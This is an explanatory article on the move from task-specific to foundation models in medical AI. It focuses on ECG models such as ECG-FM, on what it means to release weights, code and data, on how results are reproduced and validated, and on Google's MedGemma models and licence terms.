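# Why medical AI is moving from task-specific models to foundation models, and the shortage of open weights in clinical signal analysis

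## Task-specific models, foundation models and what it means to release one

Medical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or a future risk, from scans, written notes or recordings of the body's signals. Developers long built a separate model for each task. Many now train a single large model on broad data and adapt it to many tasks. Because all of those uses depend on one model, it matters more whether people outside the developer's team can obtain, run and check it.

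The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, illustrates both developments. A standard hospital ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, for about ten seconds. Clinicians perform more than 300 million ECGs a year, according to *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026). Clinical signal analysis is the reading of body signals recorded over time, including ECGs, brain waves (EEG) and the optical pulse signals that smartwatches collect (PPG).

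### One hospital, ten diagnoses

Under the older approach, a hospital that wants software to flag ten heart conditions from an ECG builds ten task-specific models. For each condition, staff gather ECGs, label each one with the right answer, and train a network whose weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output) start at random values. The labels are the expensive part. A cardiologist can label atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, from the ECG alone. Weak pumping of the heart is much harder to see on an ECG, so its label has to come from an ultrasound scan made at about the same time. The label for inherited long QT syndrome, a rhythm disorder, may require a genetic test.

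The newer approach begins with pretraining, a broad first stage before training for any particular diagnosis. A developer might, for example, train a network on a million unlabelled ECGs. Self-supervised learning makes this possible by taking the training target from the data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from language, in which the network fills the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". With ECGs, developers hide a stretch of signal or a whole lead, and the network fills it in. Nolin-Lapalme's team, based mainly at the Montreal Heart Institute, also cut each recording into two consecutive segments and trained the network to produce similar outputs for segments from the same patient and dissimilar outputs for segments from different patients. Pretraining produces an encoder, a model that turns a signal into a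 list of numbers other models can use.

The hospital then adapts the pretrained model ten times. It still needs ten labelled datasets, but each can be smaller. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of one task. Sriram, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model Artificial Intelligence for Electrocardiogram Detection of Rheumatic Mitral Stenosis*, fine-tuned an ECG model to detect a narrowed heart valve with 804 positive recordings in each round of training. Linear probing takes less computation and serves mainly as a test of the pretraining. The hospital would freeze the encoder and train one simple layer that combines the encoder's list of numbers into a valve-disease score. Since nothing else changes, a good result must come mostly from the pretraining.

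Developers usually report results as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.9 means the model ranks nine pairs in ten correctly, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model with a high value can still raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. If ten of 1,000 patients are ill, an alarm threshold that catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy produces 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

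Comparing ten models with one is a simplification, though, because a single network trained on labelled ECGs can also recognise many conditions. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained one such network to recognise 77 conditions, and pretrained another on 1.9 million ECGs without labels before fine-tuning it for the same 77. The two performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.990 on Montreal patients and 0.983 for both across seven other health systems. The pretrained network was clearly better only where labels were scarce. It reached 0.931 against 0.850 in telling apart genetic types of long QT syndrome, on 127 ECGs, but only 0.742 against 0.734 in predicting atrial fibrillation within five years, on 132,050 ECGs. This is indirect evidence of label efficiency, meaning that a model needs fewer labelled examples to do well. For these extra tasks, the team started the other network from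 its 77-condition weights, so the figures compare two kinds of prior training. They don't show how either network would compare with a model trained from random weights for a single task.

### What counts as a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University gave the large pretrained model the name "foundation model", which they defined as "any model that is trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision is the usual training method but not a requirement. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for task-specific models. The hospital in the example still ends up with ten specialised tools, but they now share a base and therefore its defects. If the pretraining ECGs included few young adults, all ten tools may be unreliable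 for young adults, whereas the same gap in one of ten separate datasets would have affected only one tool.

Gari Clifford leads the annual Challenges of PhysioNet, a public repository of physiological recordings. In *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, Clifford (2026) finds the common definitions of "foundation model" too loose and divides the term in two. A "weak" foundation model is trained on diverse data to support many tasks, while a "strong" one is a general-purpose system like GPT-4. The labels describe how strict the definition is rather than the model's quality.

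Clifford thinks no publication has come close to a strong foundation model in cardiology. Such a model would combine ECGs with scans and years of patient history, recognise rare conditions from few or no examples, and recommend the next test or drug. Its developers would also have to prove that massive pretraining clearly beats training directly on the target task, which Clifford thinks current models generally fail to show. The study Clifford describes most fully on this point tested networks pretrained on everyday photographs on medical images, so it is limited evidence about models pretrained on ECGs and applied to ECGs. Clifford's other objection, that even weak foundation models do not yet cover enough of the world to deserve the name, is harder to answer. The available ECG data come mainly from the United States, with a little from Europe and China and one dataset from Brazil, and Clifford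 finds no African data in published models.

The distinction between task-specific and foundation models is also blurred because a task-specific model can be useful beyond its original task. Clifford points out that a network trained on a single labelled task, such as predicting age from an ECG, may learn features that transfer to many others. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to detect specific heart conditions whose scores were associated with many other cardiovascular conditions at least as closely as with their targets.

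### What a developer can release

Guides to openness divide a model into parts in different ways. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia University, groups the main parts into datasets, code and weights. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) count 17 components in *The Model Openness Framework*. Five items matter most for a clinical model. The uses listed here largely follow the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

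| Item | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program that prepares an ECG and passes it through the model | With the weights, run the model on any patient |
| Weights | The numbers the model has learned | With the running code, run the model; with some labelled examples, fine-tune it for a new diagnosis |
| Training code | The program that produced the weights from data | Train the same design on other data, or retrain the original if the training data are available |
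| Training data | The recordings, and any labels, behind the model | Audit whom and what the data cover; with the training code, retrain |
| Exact test split | The list of recordings held back for the final test | With the model and those recordings, repeat the published score |

Most of these items are useful only in combination. To use the weights, other researchers need code that prepares the signal as well as code that runs the model. The Montreal team, for instance, removed slow drift and electrical interference and rescaled other hospitals' recordings to match the voltage range of its own. Anyone who skipped those steps would be testing the model on inputs unlike those used in training. Using the training code requires computing power and data. Pretraining the Montreal model took three graphics processors 14 days, which many university laboratories could manage, but the 1.9 million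 ECGs are harder to obtain.

Running a model cannot replace an audit of its training data. Mains electricity leaves a faint hum in recordings, at 50 cycles a second in some countries and 60 in others. Clifford warns that if one database supplies most of the examples of a disease, a network can learn that database's hum as a sign of the disease. An outsider with the recordings can look for such a pattern. Patient privacy is the obstacle to sharing them. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, notes that clinical data may identify patients, which also makes the models hard to publish. A common compromise is credentialed access, under which named researchers complete training and sign a data use agreement. In June 2025, PhysioNet held 215 databases open to all and more than 150 that required credentials.

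The test split is easy to release when the recordings are already public, since it is only a list of record numbers. Without it, an outsider who draws a new sample will get a different score for reasons unrelated to the model. *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis* names data splitting as one of the factors that affect reported performance. The list also lets others check that no patient appears in both the training and the test data, an overlap that inflates the score.

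"Open" is ambiguous because a release can include any combination of weights, code, data and training details. *Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open if at least its weights are available. *On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources* (Alsharid, Guo and colleagues, 2025) accepts models without weights as open source if their code, data and training details are public, because someone could in theory retrain them. Of the 56 open-source ultrasound models it identifies, 30 come without weights. A hospital would have to train any of those 30 before testing it, but could start testing a model with published weights the same day.

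White and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" for models that developers promote as open source because their weights can be downloaded. In their three-class scheme, a model released with only its architecture, final weights and basic documentation falls in the lowest class, which they consider too incomplete for others to reproduce the model fully or confirm all the developer's claims. They also discuss licences, because being able to download a file does not give someone permission to use it. They cite a count in which nearly 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had no licence.

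ECG researchers complain about a lack of both model weights and retrainable code. In *ECG-FM*, McKeen, Masood and colleagues (2025) argue that unshared weights slow the field by making results harder to reproduce and compare. Clifford finds it shocking that most of the code posted online is just the trained model, which is why the PhysioNet Challenges require code that lets others retrain it. Both complaints can be right if many groups publish no weights and many of the others publish only the trained model.

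### Repeating a result, testing on new patients, rebuilding the model

The items an outsider needs depend on what they want to check. Repeating a result means running the same model on the same test recordings to see whether the score matches. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) calls this exact reproducibility. It requires the code that runs the model, the weights, the test recordings and the split. Small differences can still appear. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* warns that software and hardware can affect a rerun of a language model with open weights. A matching score confirms the published number but doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital.

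External validation tests a model on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data. It is a harder test for the model, but the developer needs to release only the weights and running code because the tester supplies the patient data. Scores often fall in these tests. Choi and colleagues describe an ECG model for blocked coronary arteries whose AUROC fell from 0.91 in its developers' own test to 0.87 at two outside sites, where it still outperformed clinicians. The AUROC of Sriram and colleagues' valve-disease model fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Outsiders can sometimes run such a test even if the developer releases nothing. One group in Choi and colleagues' review evaluated a commercially available model on 217 patients. Testers can measure how often a closed product errs this way, but they cannot trace the errors to a design choice.

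Rebuilding the model means training it again, which requires the training code, the training data and the computing power. Training involves chance, so the new weights will differ, and the rebuilder looks for a similar score. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses the term "statistical replicability" for results that hold when the random starting values or the data split change. A successful rebuild is evidence that the method works and that the original result was not one lucky run.

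Researchers disagree about how much exact repetition matters. The 2019 paper treats it as a small part of the goal, while *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) treats it as the prerequisite for everything else. Doing it first has a practical advantage. Suppose the hospital downloads a model with a published AUROC of 0.90 and gets 0.80 on its own patients. Its staff may simply have prepared the signal wrongly, but if they have already obtained 0.90 on the original test recordings, they can look for the cause in their patients or equipment instead.

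### Three claims about the shift

Advocates claim that foundation models are becoming the default way to build medical AI. McKeen and colleagues write that these models have already replaced conventional task-specific models in ECG analysis, and *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) calls large-scale pretraining on unlabelled ECGs "the cornerstone of modern ECG intelligence". But in January 2026, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues described the state of the art as predominantly supervised, meaning trained on large labelled datasets for particular tasks. The extent of the shift may also differ between research papers and the products that clinics use.

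The developers of ECG-FM argued in 2024 that signal analysis is less open than medical imaging and language. Testing this claim requires comparing the fields item by item as of late 2026, because imaging also has gaps. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that radiology researchers share too little code and too few models, and cites RETFound, an openly released model for eye images, as the example to follow.

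The most ambitious claim is that unreleased weights and data hold back reproducibility, outside checking and clinical use. Each effect needs its own evidence. The link to reproducibility is the most direct, since nobody can rerun a model they do not have. The link to clinical use is the hardest to establish, because regulation, cost and proof of benefit to patients also affect what hospitals adopt.

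## ECG-FM: the case for foundation models, tested on hospital heart recordings

ECG-FM is an ECG foundation model from University Health Network (UHN), a group of teaching hospitals in Toronto. Its developers wanted to show that pretraining works on ordinary hospital recordings, and to give other groups a model they could download. The ECG-FM paper's first author, Kaden McKeen, is a doctoral candidate in the lab of Bo Wang, UHN's chief AI scientist, according to UHN's *Harnessing AI to Decode the Heart*.

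### The argument for a shared ECG model

The case for foundation models starts with the effort of labeling data. UHN's research archive holds 622,000 ECGs from 211,000 patients seen at two Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2018. Cardiologists had already checked the machine's reading of every recording, so labels for rhythm problems took little extra work. Labels for a weakly pumping heart were harder to get, because the team could use only ECGs recorded within seven days of the patient's ultrasound report. For a disease that nobody tests for routinely, a hospital would have to create the labels itself.

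McKeen and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces this burden. One encoder can also serve many diagnoses, so the groups that adapt it need not each repeat the pretraining.

Other groups benefit from that saving only if they can obtain the encoder, so the team objects to unshared weights. It thinks publishing the training code is not enough, because other groups often cannot afford modern self-supervised training. The team accepts that patient privacy can prevent a developer from releasing a model. But it argues that public ECG collections are now large enough to train a competitive model without private records, so privacy is no longer a general reason to withhold weights.

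ECG-FM's developers tested the claims about labels in an experiment, but they give much less support for the claim that unshared weights slow the field. The journal article doesn't count the ECG models with and without shared weights or give examples of studies that failed because they lacked a model, though either would help.

### From the 2024 preprint to the 2025 article

In its August 2024 preprint, the team made the bolder claim that ECG analysis was lagging behind other areas of medical machine learning in foundation models because of a lack of open-weight practices. In the October 2025 journal version, the team still complains about unshared weights but drops the comparison with other fields, and it describes foundation models as having already replaced task-specific ones. ECG research may really have gone from lagging on foundation models to adopting them in 14 months, though Nolin-Lapalme's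 group in Montreal saw a slower shift.

The later wording is easier to defend. The 2024 sentence claimed both that ECG analysis was behind and that closed weights were the cause, but the first claim does not imply the second. ECG researchers might have been slow to adopt foundation models because ordinary supervised networks already read ECGs well, leaving less to gain. ECG-FM's results give this explanation some support, since task-specific networks performed nearly as well on routine ECG reading once they had enough labels.

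The model also changed between the two versions. The 2024 preprint described a network with 312 million parameters, or weights, pretrained on 2.5 million samples from public collections and private hospital records. The team tested it on three kinds of task, including predicting abnormal troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. The model in the journal article has 90.9 million parameters and was trained only on public data, and the article omits the troponin task.

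Wang's laboratory switched to public data because of privacy concerns. Its download page for the preprint, WangLab UofT's *ecg-fm-preprint*, offered weights for one pretrained model and one fine-tuned model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially. In a note beside the files, the laboratory, using its other account name, bowang-lab, warned that these were not the models in the preprint. They were smaller, and it had trained them only on public data because it was concerned that the Toronto records could identify patients. It promised test results for them on full publication.

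The preprint's scores came from a model that outsiders could not download, so they could not have repeated its results, even though the model's developers were arguing for open weights. The model they could download had no published scores until the journal article made that smaller model, trained on public data, the subject of the study. Anyone citing ECG-FM's performance should therefore check which version the figure refers to.

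### How ECG-FM learns without labels

McKeen's team used a pretraining method that Oh and colleagues published in 2022. It combines a masking task from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, with two techniques designed for ECGs. The method is meant to produce an encoder that captures both fine detail, such as the shape of a single beat, and the overall state of the heart.

The pretraining recordings came from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and from six smaller collections that PhysioNet assembled for its 2021 Challenge. The team discarded ECGs with missing values or a flat lead, converted the rest to 500 measurements a second, standardised their scale and cut them into five-second segments. After setting aside data for checking and testing, the team had 1,405,625 segments for pretraining, equivalent to about 700,000 ten-second ECGs. The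 article's headline figure of 1.5 million ECGs is larger because it includes the Toronto recordings, which the team used only after pretraining.

Each segment then goes through five steps.

1. The program blanks out leads at random. Each of the 12 has a 50% chance of disappearing, so the network sees six on average, in a combination that keeps changing. There are 4,096 possible combinations.
2. A convolutional feature extractor, a stack of small filters that slide along the signal, compresses what is left. It has four layers, and each halves the length. The 2,500 measurements in a segment become 156 time steps, each covering 0.032 seconds.
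3. The program hides runs of ten consecutive time steps. One run lasts about a third of a second, long enough to cover the tall spike of a heartbeat and some of the signal around it.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes the whole sequence. Its 12 layers let every time step draw on every other, so the network can use the visible beats to work out what belongs in a gap.
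5. The network averages its outputs over all the time steps to get one summary of the segment, and the program compares that summary with those of other segments.

The amount of signal that step 3 hides takes a short calculation. Every time step has a 6.5% chance of starting a hidden run of ten. Multiplying 6.5% by ten gives 65%, but that is too high because runs overlap. It is easier to work out the chance that a time step stays visible. Ten different starting points could produce a run that covers it, and it stays visible only if none of them does. Each has a 93.5% chance of not starting a run, so the chance that all ten fail to is 0.935 multiplied by itself ten times:

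1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.511 = 0.489

The program therefore hides about 49% of the time steps, or roughly 76 of 156. With so many missing, the network cannot do well just by copying neighbouring values and has to learn how beats normally unfold.

For each hidden time step, the network has to pick the right description from a set that also contains descriptions of other hidden time steps, rather than reconstruct the signal. The program builds these descriptions from two codebooks of 320 entries each, which allow at most 102,400 combinations. The descriptions are deliberately coarse because an exact copy of the signal would include noise and other incidental details, which the network could match instead of learning about the heart.

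Step 5 matches neighbouring segments much as the Montreal model does, relying on the fact that a heart rarely changes much within ten seconds. Many other contrastive methods create a matching pair by distorting one recording, such as by adding noise or stretching it, and then teach the network to treat the two versions as equivalent. The distortion can wipe out a sign of disease, which teaches the network to ignore that sign. Pairing unaltered neighbouring segments avoids this problem.

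Because pretraining needs two segments from each recording, ECG-FM accepts only five seconds of signal, although the hospital recorded ten. Clinicians label the whole ECG, so if an abnormal beat occurs only in the first half, the second half still carries the label, and the network has to detect a beat that is not there. McKeen and colleagues found that performance on some labels improved significantly when they took the segments into account in the evaluation.

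Random lead masking should also help with devices that record fewer than 12 leads, since the network was pretrained on incomplete inputs, but McKeen's team did not test this. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) describes a newer model that was pretrained on the same Boston collection and also uses the technique. Tests with fewer leads fill the missing ones with zeros to match the masked inputs from pretraining. The two models prepare their signals differently. MS-ECG-FM keeps voltages in millivolts and applies no filtering or rescaling, so anyone comparing the two would need a separate preparation program for each.

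McKeen and colleagues did not test the components by removing them one at a time, because Oh and colleagues had already done so for the original method. The ECG-FM results therefore apply to the method as a whole and do not show how much each component contributes at this larger scale.

### Pretrained and task-specific models on the same labels

The team compared ECG-FM with task-specific models on three tasks. Two are ordinary ECG interpretation, in which a model marks whether each finding on a list, such as atrial fibrillation, is present. In the third, the model detects a low ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low value is a common sign of heart failure. The team set cut-offs for a low value at 50%, 40%, 35% and 30%.

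For each task, it trained five models on the same labelled recordings:

- ECG-FM with fine-tuning of all its weights
- the same network fine-tuned from random weights, without any pretraining
- a linear probe of the pretrained encoder
- two task-specific networks based on published ECG classifiers

The comparison with the randomly initialised network best isolates the effect of pretraining, because the two models differ only in their starting weights and in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. But that network is also easier to outperform than the two task-specific networks, because large transformers usually do badly when trained from scratch on a small dataset. Few developers would choose one for that job, and the task-specific networks are closer to what a hospital would otherwise build.

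To measure label efficiency, the team repeated the training on only part of the labelled data and tested on the same patients. It scored these runs by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this measure falls when a model raises many false alarms for a rare condition.

| Task | Source of the labels | Shares of the training data used | Fine-tuned ECG-FM against the two task-specific networks |
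|---|---|---|---|
| ECG interpretation, Toronto | Cardiologists' written readings | 100%, 50%, 10%, 1% | Ahead at about 100,000 training samples; similar plateau with more |
| ECG interpretation, Boston | Automatic reports from the ECG machine | 100%, 50%, 10%, 1% | Ahead at about 100,000 training samples; similar plateau with more |
| Low ejection fraction, Toronto | Ultrasound reports within seven days | 100%, 50%, 10% | Ahead at every size and cut-off, and still improving at the largest |

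The results with few labels support the team's argument. On the Boston interpretation task and the ejection fraction task, the linear probe beat both task-specific networks at the smallest training size and roughly matched full fine-tuning, so the encoder already held much of the useful information. The same network without pretraining did poorly with so few labels. As the labelled data grew, the probe stopped improving because one layer is too simple to make use of the extra examples.

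With more labels, ECG-FM's advantage on interpretation faded, and the fine-tuned model and the task-specific networks approached a similar level of performance. McKeen and colleagues conclude that their model "may not provide significant value downstream given sufficiently large task-specific datasets." The Montreal team found the same pattern when it compared pretrained and supervised networks. Since the two teams worked independently, the pattern is probably not specific to one dataset.

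Fine-tuned ECG-FM reached an AUROC of 0.996 for atrial fibrillation, one of the article's headline scores. This is excellent performance but weak evidence for pretraining, because cardiologists routinely label atrial fibrillation and task-specific networks caught up on interpretation.

The score of 0.929 for an ejection fraction of 40% or less is more persuasive, because the labels depend on a second test and ECG-FM led at every training size. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* also cites this task as an example of the model's label efficiency, but it is a review and adds no new results. McKeen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the task-specific networks would catch up here too with more data.

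The experiment did not test ECG-FM on rare diseases or on labels that are expensive to produce, where pretraining should matter most. One per cent of the Toronto training set is still about 5,000 ECGs, while a hospital studying an inherited rhythm disorder may have a hundred or so, as the Montreal team did for long QT syndrome. The Toronto labels were also fairly cheap, because a program extracted them from reports that clinicians had already written. ECG-FM's results make it plausible that pretraining would help in both cases.

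### How far the hospital results carry

The Toronto recordings were not used in pretraining, and McKeen and colleagues present the results on them as strong evidence that the model generalises across datasets. This is fair for the encoder, which grouped recordings from an unfamiliar hospital by properties that cardiologists care about, before any training on labels. When the researchers plotted its outputs for Toronto ECGs on a two-dimensional map, normal rhythms formed a distinct cluster, slow and fast heartbeats lay at opposite ends of a larger region, and atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, were separate from both.

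The team fine-tuned the diagnostic models on Toronto patients and tested them on other Toronto patients, which is not external validation. The results show a hospital in another country that the encoder is worth fine-tuning on its own labels, but not how well a ready-made Toronto model would perform on its patients. Outside groups have since compared ECG-FM with other encoders, and the Oldenburg benchmark is the most useful of those comparisons.

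The test within Toronto was realistic. No patient appeared in both the training and test data, and the team also separated the two by date, which imitates using a model on patients who arrive after it was developed. The team also kept the 12.4% of ECGs in the interpretation test set that cardiologists had marked as low quality, which many research datasets would have left out.

The Boston labels deserve more caution because they come from the ECG machine's automatic reports. A high score there means that the model's output matches that of another computer program, which may itself be wrong. The team found that the remaining gaps between the Boston and Toronto scores were concentrated in findings where a cardiologist's judgement probably matters. The team attributes these gaps to label quality rather than to the model, which is plausible, but Boston cardiologists would have to re-read a sample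 to settle it. Because anyone can download the Boston recordings, the team released the task as a public benchmark.

McKeen and colleagues also mapped which parts of a recording the fine-tuned models weighted most heavily. When a model detected a pacemaker, it gave the most weight to the sharp electrical spikes that pacemakers produce, which suggests that it was not relying on an irrelevant feature of the recording. The team treats these maps only as a rough guide.

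### What the training run cost

McKeen and colleagues say that self-supervised training is often prohibitively expensive, even for groups that have the code. They report that their own pretraining run took 9.51 days on three Nvidia A100 chips, which works out to about 685 chip-hours.

The A100 dates from 2020, and renting one is now fairly cheap. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, from the computing-price tracker Silicon Data, put the A100 rental index at $1.64 an hour in November 2026. At that rate, the run would cost about $1,120. The large cloud companies charge more. *nvidia a100 pricing* (2026), a comparison by Thunder Compute, which rents out chips itself, lists the 80-gigabyte version that McKeen's team used at $3.43 an hour from Amazon and $5.03 from Google, so the run would cost roughly $2,350 or $3,440. The larger network in the 2024 preprint needed four A100s for 16.5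 days, or 1,584 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,600 at the index price.

These sums cover one successful run. Developers usually make several attempts before they find settings that work, and they also pay for storage and skilled staff. Ten full attempts would cost about $11,200 in chip rental. Chips can also be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip. A laboratory that already owns an A100 could avoid the rental market, but a single run would occupy the chip for about four weeks.

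A funded research group in a rich country can afford a few thousand dollars for computing. A hospital without a research budget may not be able to, and larger models would cost more. For a model of ECG-FM's size, the cost of computing is a weak argument for sharing weights, and comparability is a better one. Two groups that pretrain the same design separately will end up with different weights. If both start from the same downloaded weights, they can attribute a difference in their results to what they did afterwards.

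Anyone can download both sources of ECG-FM's pretraining data, and McKeen and colleagues have published their code for preparing the data and training the model. As of March 2026, their GitHub page also included the pretraining configuration file and linked to two sets of weights, one for the encoder and one for a version fine-tuned on the Boston data. Outsiders can therefore run the model or retrain it from scratch, which is unusual for a clinical model.

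Data are the obstacle to improving on the encoder or checking its hospital results. The public collections the team used contain somewhat under 900,000 ECGs, and more computing power cannot make them more varied. Clifford's finding that published models include no African data applies here too, and only agreements with more hospitals would change that. Labels that link an ECG to an ultrasound scan or a genetic test are even scarcer because they require access to the rest of the patient's record.

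ECG-FM's best evidence depends on that kind of link. The ejection fraction results come from private Toronto records. The hospital network has not released the records, and for privacy reasons it has also withheld the models fine-tuned on them. Other groups therefore cannot reproduce the 0.929 score, but they could fine-tune the public encoder on their own ECGs and ultrasound reports and see whether they get a similar one.

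## MedGemma and the imaging encoders: open weights for medical text and pictures

When ECG-FM's developers wrote in 2024 that heart-signal analysis lagged behind other medical fields, outsiders could already download foundation models for eye photographs and tissue slides. In May 2025, Google added MedGemma, a broader model that takes medical text and images and answers in text. By December 2026, developers had downloaded MedGemma models more than 10 million times and published over 1,000 derivatives, according to Google figures reported by Faisal (2026) in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*. The 2024 comparison holds up fairly well for weights, although the strongest language models are closed. It is much weaker for training data, which imaging developers mostly keep private.

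### MedGemma from 2025 to 2026

Google made the first MedGemma by further training Gemma 3, its general open-weight model, on medical material. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Images first pass through MedSigLIP, an encoder with 400 million parameters that Google also released separately. Google Research's *MedGemma* recommends MedSigLIP for classifying images and searching for similar ones, so MedSigLIP is the closest counterpart to ECG-FM's encoder.

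The extra training improved the model's results on both text and images. On MedQA, multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the 4B model answered 64.4% correctly, against 50.7% for the Gemma 3 model it started from, The Decoder reported. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from the same Boston hospital as ECG-FM's main dataset, its F1 score rose from 81.2 to 88.9. F1 combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches.

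MedGemma 1.5 followed in January 2026, in the 4B size only. It added support for whole CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and comparisons between a patient's successive chest X-rays. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with its predecessor and with Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger Google model with closed weights.

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
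| MedQA exam questions | 64.4 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| MedXpertQA, harder questions (text only) | 14.2 | 16.4 | 78.2 |
| Questions about patient records (EHRQA) | 67.6 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (EyePACS) | 64.9 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions on tissue images | 69.8 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Conditions in MRI scans | 51.3 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Questions about radiology images (SlakeVQA) | 72.3 | 59.8 | 62.8 |

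*All scores are percentages. SlakeVQA measures overlap with the reference answer, and the other rows measure accuracy.*

The small open model beat the large closed one on several imaging tests but lost badly on written medical reasoning. In early 2026, getting the best available answers to written medical questions meant sending them to a company's server. Many language models can be downloaded, but hospitals cannot inspect or keep a copy of the ones that score highest, so language is a poor example of an open field, at least at the top end.

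Some of the gains from version 1 to version 1.5 also partly reflect training on data similar to the test data. Google added EHRQA's training questions to the 4B model's training data only in version 1.5, which explains part of the 22-point jump. The MRI test scans came from the same private collection as 167,674 training examples, so MedGemma 1.5 had been trained on scans from the same clinics, an advantage that Gemini 3 Pro may not have had. Version 1.5 scored lower than version 1 on SlakeVQA, but a hospital that has the old weights can keep using them.

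Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It is built on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, which keeps it fast. The smaller, E4B, can run on a phone without an internet connection.

The main new ability is calling other software. Asked about a patient's kidney function, the model can write a database query that fetches the relevant blood tests, then write a short program that applies the standard formula. Taiwan's Liberty Times, in 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), gives Google's scores for both sizes beside those of the Gemma 4 models underneath:

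| Test | Size | Gemma 4 | MedGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (multi-step work in patient records) | 26B | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| MedAgentBench | E4B | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified (clinical formulas) | 26B | 66.2% | 72.8% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | E4B | 37.9% | 59.1% |

Medical training raised scores on record tasks by about five points at either size, and raised the small model's calculation score by 21 points. The general model already did most of what the larger medical model can do. This qualifies the claim that medical foundation models are becoming the default, because a developer with a powerful enough server might reasonably start from a general model instead. The small model also scored 82.3% on MedQA, up from its predecessor's 69.1%, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Some of that gain probably came from Gemma 4 rather than the medical training.

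Size still limits who can use which version. The 26B model needs about 58 gigabytes of memory, and Google recommends a data-centre or workstation chip with at least 80. A compressed E4B needs only 4 to 5 gigabytes, but Faisal points out that Google has published no accuracy scores for that build. A clinic that installs it on a phone would have to measure how compression affected its accuracy.

### What the licence allows

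To download MedGemma's weights from Hugging Face, a developer must log in and accept the terms of Health AI Developer Foundations, Google's programme for medical models. Google's *MedGemma model card* states that requests are processed immediately, so this step records who agreed to the terms, but there is no review like the one for credentialed patient data.

Those terms allow a hospital to fine-tune MedGemma and test it on old records, but not to let the model guide patient care until a regulator has authorised that use. A separate policy lists prohibited uses. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 itself under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, so Google attached the restrictions when it added the medical training. The *MedGemma 2* entry in Toolome, a directory of biology software, lists the model's commercial status as unclear and advises asking Google before building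 it into a product. ECG-FM's MIT licence is far more permissive than MedGemma's terms.

The restriction on clinical use fits the model's limitations. On its developer page, *MedGemma*, Google said of the earlier versions that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" and would probably need fine-tuning. InfoQ (2025) reported that when the first version came out, a user tried it on a chest X-ray from a patient with tuberculosis, and it described the lungs as clear. One missed case is little evidence of the error rate, but because the weights are open, anyone with a few hundred tuberculosis X-rays can measure it without asking Google.

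### Most of the new scans came from private collections

An outsider can learn little about a model's training data from its open weights. Google trained the first MedGemma on public collections such as MIMIC-CXR and private ones used under licence or with participants' consent. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives more detail about the data added for version 1.5, which include 605,732 chest X-ray examples from a hospital system in India, 282,963 CT studies from a chain of US clinics and 335,825 tissue slides.

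The report lists about 1.59 million new imaging examples in eight collections. Only two of the eight, one of chest X-rays and one of skin lesions, are named public collections, and they contribute about 80,000 examples, or 5%. An outsider could download every recording needed to retrain ECG-FM but would lack nearly all of the new imaging examples needed to retrain MedGemma 1.5.

The scores have the same problem, because half of the ten additional test collections that the report lists are internal to Google. These include the slides used for the report's most dramatic result, where the overlap between the model's written diagnosis and the pathologist's rose from 2.2 to 49.4 on a scale of 100. Other groups cannot repeat that test, though they can run the model on their own slides.

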